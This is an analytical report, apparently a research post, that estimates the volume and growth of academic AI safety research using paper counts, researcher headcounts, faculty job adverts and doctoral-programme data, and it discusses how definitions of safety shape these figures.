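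The definition therefore affects the growth rate as well as the share. Between 2022 and 2025, safety's share grew sixfold in the narrow three-conference count but only by about a third in the broad one. Researchers were already publishing many papers on biased or inaccurate language models before ChatGPT, so a count that includes those papers starts much higher.

Silva measured how much two definitions of safety can differ on the same papers, using 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. Roytburg and Miller treat robustness, uncertainty and explainability as parts of safety. Silva's model put only 27% of the papers in its safety class, with 31% under reliability, 32% under general machine learning and the rest under ethics.

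The largest estimate by number of papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of the Georgetown research centre CSET. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 AI safety articles were published between 2018 and 2023. ETO trained a model to find anything "in the ballpark" of AI safety or security, and it warns that the model sometimes includes irrelevant articles. The number published each year grew by 312% over the period, but safety still made up only about 2% of AI research.

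| Estimate | What counts as safety | Divided by | Period | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-conference count | Misalignment and risks from advanced models | Papers at ICLR and ICML | 2026 | 8.3% |
| Silva | Nearly the same | Papers at ten conferences | 2025 | 6.4% |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Also discrimination, hate speech and false information | Papers at leading machine learning and computational linguistics conferences | 2025 | About 12% |
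| ETO | Anything close to AI safety or security | AI articles with English titles and abstracts | 2018–2023 | About 2% |

ETO's share is low despite its broad definition, in large part because of the years it covers. The three conferences accepted 215 safety papers out of 22,661 between 2019 and 2023, or 0.9%. ETO's 2% for nearly the same years is about twice as high, as one would expect from a broader definition. The conference share rose to 8.3% only after ETO's period had ended.

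The share also depends on what counts as AI research. If 45,000 articles are 2% of the total, ETO must count more than two million AI articles. Many of these are presumably by people who apply AI to medical scans or crop yields, and who have less reason to write about AI safety than someone who trains language models. The conference figures cover the part of AI research closest to the development of new models.

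The share of AI research about safety may also have changed more than ETO's figures suggest. An earlier edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, covered 2017 to 2022 and found about 30,000 articles, again 2% of the total. The two periods overlap in five of their six years and ETO rounds to the nearest whole percent, so a jump in 2023 alone would barely show.

### The countries and universities that publish most

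ETO has since published figures for 2019 to 2024. Researchers at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles (21% of the total), and researchers at Chinese organisations contributed to 6,772 (12%). Germany, the United Kingdom and India follow with 2,300 to 2,600 each. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period, and American output by 66%. China's total would be higher if ETO included articles published only in Chinese.

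The American lead is larger among the most cited tenth of articles from each year, where the United States has 30% and China 16%.

These country shares can't be reliably compared with ETO's earlier ones. ETO put the American share at 40% for 2017–2022, 30% for 2018–2023 and now 21%. The 30% share implies about 13,500 American articles. The latest American total is lower, but it should be higher, because the new period replaces 2018 with 2024 and American output was growing. ETO has therefore probably changed its data or its classifier.

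Eight of the ten organisations with the most articles are universities or public research bodies, and the other two are companies. The table lists the academic ones.

| Institution | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Highly cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | 646 | 90.3 | 126 |
| Tsinghua University | 588 | 56.5 | 145 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 50.9 | 83 |
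| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 452 | 73.5 | 86 |
| Stanford University | 445 | 71.1 | 93 |
| University of California, Berkeley | 412 | 84.4 | 87 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | 358 | 53.0 | Outside the top ten |
| Technical University of Munich | 340 | 27.5 | Outside the top ten |

Tsinghua has the largest number of highly cited articles, although Carnegie Mellon's articles are cited more on average. A few very famous papers can raise an average a lot, so the last column is probably the better guide to how often an institution publishes influential work.

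The totals don't show which universities give safety the highest priority, because they aren't divided by each institution's whole AI output. Carnegie Mellon publishes so much AI research that it could lead this list while devoting a smaller share of its effort to safety than a university with 50 articles. ETO also defines safety broadly. In its first edition, it listed algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning among the prominent areas, so many of the 646 articles may have little to do with alignment.

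No small group of universities dominates the field either. ETO's percentages imply about 56,000 safety articles for 2019–2024. The eight institutions in the table contributed to at most 3,735 of these, or less than 7%, and to fewer if they co-wrote any.

### How much of the growth comes from universities?

The three-conference count included a search of the safety papers' full texts for ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, with a language model checking each match. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with retrievable text had one, and the other 804 (84%) had no detected tie. The count's stated conclusion is that most of the growth comes from outside the established safety community.

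That seems right, even allowing for errors. The search covered only the first page of each paper and the start of the acknowledgments. The compilers estimate that they missed about 10% of the organisational ties, and correcting for that would raise the 150 to only about 167.

Some of the 804 papers may come from technology companies that weren't on the list, government laboratories or independent researchers rather than universities. The 150 with ties may also include plenty of university research. Open Philanthropy, which also funds university research, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 safety papers since 2019, far more than any other philanthropic funder. The compilers credit Mila, a Montreal research institute closely linked to local universities, with leading 46 papers, though they say their method was generous to it.

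Many papers also have authors from both universities and companies, so anyone counting them has to decide how to classify them. Google DeepMind staff appear as authors on 107 of the safety papers, but they led only 42 by the compilers' count.

Even a paper written entirely at a university may follow a company's agenda. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that companies have drawn academics towards their own topics because they have the money and computing power and hire much of the talent. Academics then spend their time testing or improving the companies' products. As evidence, they point out that only 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 dealt with harm to users' thinking or mental health. They found none on deskilling, where people lose abilities they hand over to AI. But they say their explanations rest heavily on their own perception, and they list several besides company influence, such as the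 difficulty of measuring slow psychological harm.

None of these counts measures whether the papers are useful, so a department that doubled its safety papers wouldn't necessarily have made anything safer. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and used Claude to keep those it was confident were about safety. The database now has close to 4,000. Its author, a former trader new to the field, has the impression that most of them are not substantive and that academics write them to earn citations and jobs rather than to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but hasn't measured this.

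### Did researchers just relabel existing work?

Even if all these figures are accurate, the research itself may not have changed much. Researchers have long studied how to explain a model's decisions or trick an image classifier. If they now call the same work "AI safety" because the term is fashionable, that alone would raise the share.

Interpretability is the subfield most likely to be inflating the count of safety papers, since it is the largest and much of it resembles older work on explaining models. It can be excluded using Silva's yearly figures. Interpretability and closely related work made up 19 of 34 safety papers (55.9%) in 2020 and about 417 of 1,282 (32.5%) in 2025.

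| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability, share of all accepted papers | 0.3% | 2.1% |
| Other safety research, share of all accepted papers | 0.2% | 4.3% |
| All safety research | 0.5% | 6.4% |

Interpretability accounts for less than a third of the total rise in safety's share of papers. Even if every interpretability paper were old work under a new name, research on other safety topics would still have grown about twentyfold as a share of all papers.

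Its growth doesn't look like just relabelling either. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* counts preprints on arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review. Its search terms were mechanistic interpretability and two specific methods, because "interpretability" alone matched almost all of general machine learning. The count rose from about 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, or 19 times as many. One of the methods uses sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that are easier to understand. Researchers who only wanted to give older work a fashionable label would have had little reason to use them.

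The sceptic has a better case with attacks on models. Under Silva's rules, research on fooling an ordinary image classifier counts as reliability research, but the same kind of research on a large language model counts as safety research. A professor who spent 2020 changing pixels so that a classifier mistook a cat for a dog, and who spent 2025 writing prompts that get a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock, would go from publishing no safety papers to publishing several. The later work is new and deals with systems that can do more damage, but it may not reflect any new concern about safety.

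Much of the growth in safety research is in areas with counterparts in ordinary machine learning. Work on attacking, defending, constraining and testing models rose from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025, according to Silva. The share on agent foundations, which has no obvious counterpart in ordinary machine learning, fell from 17.6% to 0.6%.

Alignment training is similarly hard to classify. Training from human feedback began partly as safety research and is now a standard step in building a chatbot. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found 25 preprints on it in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025, and attributes the rise to its adoption as standard practice. A paper that uses human feedback to make a model more pleasant to talk to could count as alignment research, depending on how its authors present it.

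Under the broad definition, safety's share of papers rose by about three percentage points between 2022 and 2025, while under the narrow definition it rose by about five. This suggests that some research was new to the whole area and some moved within it towards the risks of advanced models, because the broad share would have stayed level if researchers had only moved existing work from one part of the broad field to another. The comparison is rough because the two counts cover different conferences, and an author can get a paper into a keyword count just by adding a sentence about safety to the abstract.

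Such token sentences are unlikely to explain most of the rise in the narrow share. After Silva removed papers that treated safety as a side note, the remaining group still grew in much the same way. The ethics share stayed at roughly 5–7% throughout, so it didn't fall as safety's rose. If the reliability share did fall, the sceptic would have much stronger evidence, and someone could check this with the published data from the three-conference count. They would also have to compare full papers by the same researchers before and after 2023, because a model given only abstracts can't distinguish a new project from an old one with a new introduction.

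### Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together

The number of AI safety papers has grown, but safety research remains largely separate from AI ethics research. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conference venues between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 matched both.

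They then built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers. They report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their collaborations with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers.

The three percentages are consistent if, of every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each, with none involving anyone else. Yet Roytburg and Miller classed 2,328 authors, or 51%, as mixed because their papers matched keywords from both fields. The headline figure therefore seems either to leave these authors out or to assign them to one side. If it leaves them out, it exaggerates the separation.

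However, an author needs very little to count as mixed. A safety researcher whose abstract mentions fairness once would qualify, even if they had never worked with anyone in AI ethics. So it is hard to tell from this study how much the two groups collaborate.

Its other evidence suggests a real but smaller gap. In 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, the two can reach each other within five steps through shared co-authors, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random. They also stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields. But the figure was still 52.9% with shuffled labels, so a few prolific people would connect much of this network whatever its members studied.

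Safety and ethics researchers publish at many of the same conferences but write about different things. In Silva's count, 97% of safety papers and 66% of ethics papers appeared at machine learning or language processing conferences. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts.

Some of that difference comes from the sorting rules, since a paper on biased language models is usually classed as ethics. To account for this, Silva also recorded the words that authors use for racial harm, however their paper was classed. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. The others included studies of toxic-language filters that wrongly flag African American English, so a measure meant to make a model safer harms some of its users.

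Roytburg and Miller blame separate conferences, funding and university departments for the divide. But their data cover only co-authorship, and researchers who never write together may still read and cite one another's work.

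## How many academics work on AI safety, and are departments hiring for it?

Nobody has counted the academics who work on AI safety. The most detailed headcount covers the whole field, and most of the people counted work for companies, nonprofits or governments. Estimates from conference data range from 170 to 3,100 academics publishing on safety from 2020 to 2025, depending largely on the definitions used. Some departments now advertise posts that mention safety, usually alongside security or trustworthiness, but the main survey of North American computing departments doesn't break hiring down by subject.

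### The field as a whole

The headcount is in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people working half-time count as one. The count for the field was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs in 2022. The same person updated it in September 2025 to about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs.

The compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then visited their websites. After checking each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, the compiler made an intuitive guess at its number of FTEs. For companies, the compiler tried to count only people who work full time on technical safety, and estimated 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI.

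Readers soon found mistakes. One noticed that Apart Research appeared twice in the technical table, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and the compiler agreed that this was an error. Removing either row would still leave a total of roughly 600. The two published versions of the estimate give 604 and 620 active FTEs.

Most of the other corrections to the technical table would raise the total. Someone at Berkeley's CHAI thought it had about 18 technical FTEs, not 10. Another reader believed Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. But the non-technical table lists 25 FTEs for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and an employee there said perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant to the governance of transformative AI.

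One reader suspected that the technical total was 50–100% too low, which would put the true figure at 900 to 1,200. The new estimate for 2016 is more than 100 technical FTEs, while the old one was fewer than 50. The reader inferred that each update adds people who had already been in the field for years, so the current figure must be missing people too.

That argument is weakened by the fact that the compiler had also changed the model. In the old version, each organisation started small and grew steadily. The new one uses each organisation's current size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind has 30 safety FTEs in 2010. Much of the increase in the historical figures therefore comes from the new assumption. The total is probably too low, since it omits people at unlisted organisations, but the 50–100% figure has little support.

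The doubling since 2022 is also uncertain. The 2022 total included about 80 people outside the listed organisations, among them independent researchers, academics and trainees, but the 2025 table has no such group. Without those 80 people, the total grew 2.7-fold, from about 220 to 600. Applying the 2025 table and its constant organisation sizes to 2022, however, gives about 400 technical FTEs for that year and growth of only half since then.

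The non-technical figures are even harder to compare. The 2022 count covered research on governance and policy. The 2025 table also includes campaign groups, such as Pause AI with 20 FTEs, and a regulator, the European AI Office, with 50.

### How the headcount treats academics

Universities account for about a fifth of the technical total. Sixteen of the active entries, including Harvard's student group, are university centres, professors' research groups or individual professors. Together they have 131 FTEs. The largest is the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20.

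The table gives each group a single number and doesn't separate professors from postdoctoral researchers or doctoral students. Scott Niekum's group at UMass Amherst is listed as four FTEs, which could mean a professor and three students or a larger group working part-time on safety. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, is listed as one FTE, so any students he supervises aren't counted. Harvard's student group is listed as five FTEs, although its members are also studying for degrees.

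The compiler seems to have chosen academics partly by who came to mind. Most of the table is in order of founding year, but six older university entries, totalling 54 FTEs, come near the end, after organisations founded in 2025, so the compiler probably added them late. Among the instructors in the earlier table of safety courses, who include Hazan, Henderson, Wang and Barak, only Niekum appears by name.

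The gaps are larger in China. Tsinghua University, which ranks second in ETO's count of safety articles, has no entry. ETO uses a much broader definition, but it would be surprising if nobody at Tsinghua met the narrower one. The reader from CHAI pointed out that several Chinese groups were missing even though they have "AI safety" in their names.

This bias reflects how the field developed. Silva draws on earlier research that describes AI safety as a community with its own terminology, funders and sources, which developed mainly outside universities. A list that starts from known safety organisations is much more likely to include members of that community than a professor who recently moved into the subject from computer security.

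### Why have papers grown so much faster than staff?

Full-time-equivalent staff in technical AI safety roughly doubled between 2022 and 2025, while safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences rose more than fifteenfold. The paper counts, like the three-conference figure in the previous section, come from *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*

| Measure | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
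|---|---|---|---|
| Technical FTEs at listed organisations | about 300 | about 600 | 2 times |
| Non-technical FTEs | about 100 | about 500 | 5 times |
| Google Scholar profiles tagged "AI governance" | 45 | more than 300 | nearly 7 times |
| Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 48 | 744 | 15.5 times |
| All papers at the same conferences | 4,998 | 12,249 | 2.5 times |

The main reason is probably that the two measures cover different people. About 16% of the 2026 safety papers had a detected tie to an established safety organisation or funder, compared with about a third (roughly 450 of 1,330) for 2019 to 2025. The source of that count describes the decline in this share as slight, but by these figures it has about halved. Most of the new papers come from researchers who would be hard to find on any list of safety organisations, and many of them presumably work at universities.

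Part-time work widens the gap. Suppose ten professors of natural language processing each spend a fifth of their time on safety. Together they amount to two full-time equivalents, but they could easily publish ten safety papers a year with their students. The headcount would leave out all ten, because none belongs to a safety organisation. The compiler acknowledged this problem and considered adding an "other" category for such people.

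Researchers have also changed where they publish. In 2022, people working on alignment produced more than 400 preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, but the three conferences accepted 48 safety papers. If some of those people now send their work to conferences, the number of conference papers can rise a lot without anyone new joining the field.

The established groups may also be publishing more per person. In 2026, 150 papers had a tie to a safety organisation or funder, even without counting NeurIPS papers. That is at least triple the number in 2022, when there were only 48 papers in total. But a tie can be a grant to a university group that isn't in the headcount, so some of those papers also come from people who weren't counted.

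Silva found that 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, such as the percentage of attacks that succeed against a model. A doctoral student with access to a few models can run these tests much faster than a study that needs human participants, but nobody has measured whether this speed has increased the number of papers per person.

Some of the rise also comes from authors describing their work differently, especially work on attacks on language models. All of these explanations could be true even if universities did not hire many safety specialists. Many of the new authors could be people who already had academic jobs or doctoral places and switched topics.

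### How many academics publish on safety?

Roytburg and Miller's data on conference authors allow a rough estimate of how many people work on AI safety. Their data include 13,426 authors whose relevant papers from 2020 to 2025 matched safety keywords. Of these, 9,634 matched only safety keywords and 3,792 also matched ethics keywords. The dataset doesn't separate academics from company researchers, and its definition of safety is broad.

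The estimate therefore needs three assumptions:

1. **How many papers an author needs.** The low estimate includes only the 1,233 authors who had at least two relevant papers and matched no ethics keywords. The high estimate includes all 13,426.
2. **What counts as safety.** Silva's classifier put only 27% of a set of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers in its narrower safety class. Both estimates assume that the number of authors shrinks by the same proportion.
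3. **How many are academics.** The low estimate assumes half, which is a guess. The high estimate assumes 85%, because universities and public research bodies have 84% of the articles credited to the ten most productive organisations in ETO's data.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at the start | 1,233 | 13,426 |
| After narrowing the definition (27%) | 333 | 3,625 |
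| Academics only (50% or 85%) | about 170 | about 3,100 |

The true number could still fall outside this range. The low estimate probably removes too many people at the second step, because someone with two papers is more likely to be a safety specialist than someone with one. The dataset also leaves out NeurIPS and ICML for 2025, the year with the most safety research. By Silva's count, those two conferences published 43% of that year's papers at ten leading venues.

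Few of these people are likely to work on safety full time. Among authors with only safety matches, 87% had a single paper in the dataset. Many of the papers are recent, so some of these authors must have been doctoral students starting a career in the field. Others must have written one paper and gone back to their usual subject.

Converting the totals into FTEs brings the two estimates closer together. If each of the 170 regular authors spent half their time on safety, that would be 85 FTEs. If each of the 3,100 authors spent a tenth, it would be 310. The headcount's 131 university FTEs fall between these figures, so the headcount may estimate the amount of academic work better than the number of people doing it. But the fractions of time are guesses, and not everyone who published during those six years was active at the same time.

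### What do departments advertise for?

A few recent job advertisements mention AI safety, but most of these list it as one of several options and tend to emphasise security. Advertisements are better evidence of a department's plans than a professor's change of interests, because the department chooses which subject gets the post.

Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society* is one of the most explicit job advertisements about AI safety. It lists "AI Safety & Trustworthiness" as an area of interest for posts that start in September 2026, with platform integrity, bot detection, secure AI and attacks on AI systems as examples. The school would also consider specialists in misinformation or online harassment, so it could fill the posts without hiring anyone who works on alignment.

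Johns Hopkins is hiring on a much larger scale. According to the Whiting School of Engineering's *Tenure Track Faculty 2025 2026*, the school hired 22 tenure-track professors in AI in the previous year and plans to add 150 in total. "Security and Safety of Autonomous Systems" is one of seven clusters in its search, alongside subjects such as medicine and scientific discovery. An equal split would give that cluster about 21 of the 150 posts, but the school doesn't promise an equal split in the advertisement. The phrase "autonomous systems" suggests robots and vehicles at least as much as language models.

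Other departments' job adverts use related terms. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Tenure Track Faculty Position at CU Boulder* advertises a post in trustworthy and scalable AI systems, and mentions using formal mathematical methods to reason about safety and fairness. The University of Georgia's *Hiring Tenure Track Assistant Professor Positions* advertises one post in AI security and another in system security. The University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence* is open to candidates who specialise in cybersecurity or in trustworthiness, explainability or fairness.

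An alignment researcher could apply for several of these jobs, and a department might use a broad label to attract more candidates. But the same label also lets it hire someone who works on bot detection. To learn which kind of researcher departments chose, someone would have to look up who got each post and what they publish.

These five examples can't show how common such posts are. The closest thing to a count of all advertisements comes from Craig Wills of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, who has tracked computer science hiring for more than ten years. His *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (2023) covered 865 tenure-track posts at 423 institutions for 2024. Wills warned that the areas departments advertise don't necessarily match the areas of the people they hire.

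AcademicJobs, a recruitment site, reports a review that found 588 tenure-track computer science posts at 311 American institutions in 2026, and gives a fall of 33% since 2024. The review may be a later edition of the same research, since the two totals imply a similar fall of 32%. Most of the drop comes from institutions that stopped advertising. Those still hiring advertised an average of 1.9 posts each, compared with 2.0 in 2024.

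AI, data mining and machine learning made up 29% of the 2026 posts (about 171), the highest share on record according to the site, and security made up 21% (about 123). The number of AI posts has grown since 2024 only if AI's share that year was below 20%, because 171 posts would have been about 20% of the 865 advertised then. Safety posts presumably fall under AI or security, depending on the advertisement, and can't be separated from either total.

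The Computing Research Association's annual survey doesn't show how many new faculty work on AI safety. Its *Appendix* lists tables of new faculty by rank, gender, ethnicity and previous position, but none by research area.

### Who pays for the posts?

A post that a university funds from its ordinary budget is stronger evidence of a department's priorities than one funded by a donor, because the department usually has to give up a hire in another subject. When a donor funds a post, the donor may have a say in its subject, and the department may give up nothing.

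The posts at Binghamton, Colorado, Georgia and Arizona are probably ordinary ones, because all four universities are public and none of the job titles includes a donor's name. If so, they are modest but real commitments to AI security and trustworthiness, whatever the new professors end up working on.

Johns Hopkins's 150 posts include 30 Bloomberg Distinguished Professorships, named after the donor Michael Bloomberg, so at least a fifth of the expansion is linked to private giving. It is unconfirmed how many of those 30 will go to the security and safety cluster.

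Harvey Mudd College's *Segal Endowed Professorship in AI* (2026) advertises a new endowed chair, named after Jenna and Paul Segal, that starts in July 2027. The listed subject areas include machine learning theory, large language models and software engineering but not safety, although a safety researcher who works on language models could apply.

Most outside funding for AI safety has gone to people who already have academic jobs. Grants for research or course buyouts can change what a professor works on without creating a new position, and the department can return to its previous research and teaching when the grant ends.

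### University research centres

All seven university centres in the headcount tables opened before 2020. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005 and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012. CHAI at Berkeley and the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge followed in 2016, and the Stanford Center for AI Safety in 2018. Georgetown's CSET and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI both opened in 2019, and neither works only on safety.

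Most of the 30 organisations in the technical table founded in 2023 or later are outside universities. Only one is clearly a university group, Shi Feng's at George Washington University, which has three of the 30 organisations' 243 FTEs. The largest are the UK government's AI Security Institute with 50, the evaluation organisation METR with 31 and the interpretability company Goodfire with 29.

Universities have also lost AI safety groups. The technical table lists three closures, all in 2024. Two were at universities: the Future of Humanity Institute and an alignment group at New York University led by Sam Bowman. By the table's method, technical FTEs at universities fell from 143 in 2022 to 131 in 2025.

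That decline may not be real. The method assigns every group its current size in all earlier years, so it misses growth within existing groups, such as a professor taking on five new doctoral students since 2022. A new company with a website is also easier to find than a new professor's group. The figures still suggest that few universities have created a visible safety centre since ChatGPT's release, even though academics are publishing far more on the subject.

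### Doctoral places

Doctoral students do much of the research in computer science, so the number of PhD places affects how fast academic safety research can grow. That number has started to fall in the United States and Canada. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* tracks 63 departments that reported data every year from 2020 to 2025.

| The same 63 departments | Earlier | 2025 | Change |
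|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for doctoral places | 19,913 (2022) | 35,490 | +78% |
| New computer science doctoral students | 1,714 (2021, the peak) | 1,446 | −16% |
| All computer science doctoral students | 8,059 (2020) | 10,056 | +25% |
| Computer science doctorates awarded | 897 (2020) | 1,351 | +51% |

Almost all of the 16% fall happened in 2025. The total number of students is still at a record because earlier, larger intakes haven't finished. Applicants for AI safety doctorates are therefore competing with many more people for fewer places, and a department that admits more safety students probably has to admit fewer in other fields.

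The association reports the specialties of new doctoral graduates, and AI and machine learning have the largest share. It is unconfirmed whether safety has its own category. Inside Higher Ed reported that in an earlier edition, 28% of doctorates were in AI or machine learning, followed by human-computer interaction, security, software engineering, and robotics and vision. Safety research could have appeared under several of these headings.

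A very rough estimate is that about 38 of the people who earned computing doctorates from the surveyed departments in 2025 specialised in safety. This assumes that 28% of the 2,198 doctorates were still in AI or machine learning (about 615), and that the safety share among those matched the 6.1% of papers at the three conferences that year. The true number may well be lower, because doctoral theses take years and many of the 2025 graduates chose their subjects before the surge in safety papers.

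Few of those graduates would become professors soon. Among all doctoral graduates of American departments, 62% of those with known jobs went into industry and 32% into academia, often as postdoctoral researchers. At those rates, about 12 of the 38 safety graduates would stay in academia.

The United Kingdom reserves some doctoral places for AI safety at publicly funded training centres in safe or trusted AI, one at the University of York and one run jointly by King's College London and Imperial College London. Such centres recruit a group of students each year and give them shared training as well as individual supervisors, which makes them a longer commitment than one professor taking on a student interested in alignment. The centres' intake sizes, budgets and start dates are unconfirmed, so it is unclear how many places they have added since 2022.
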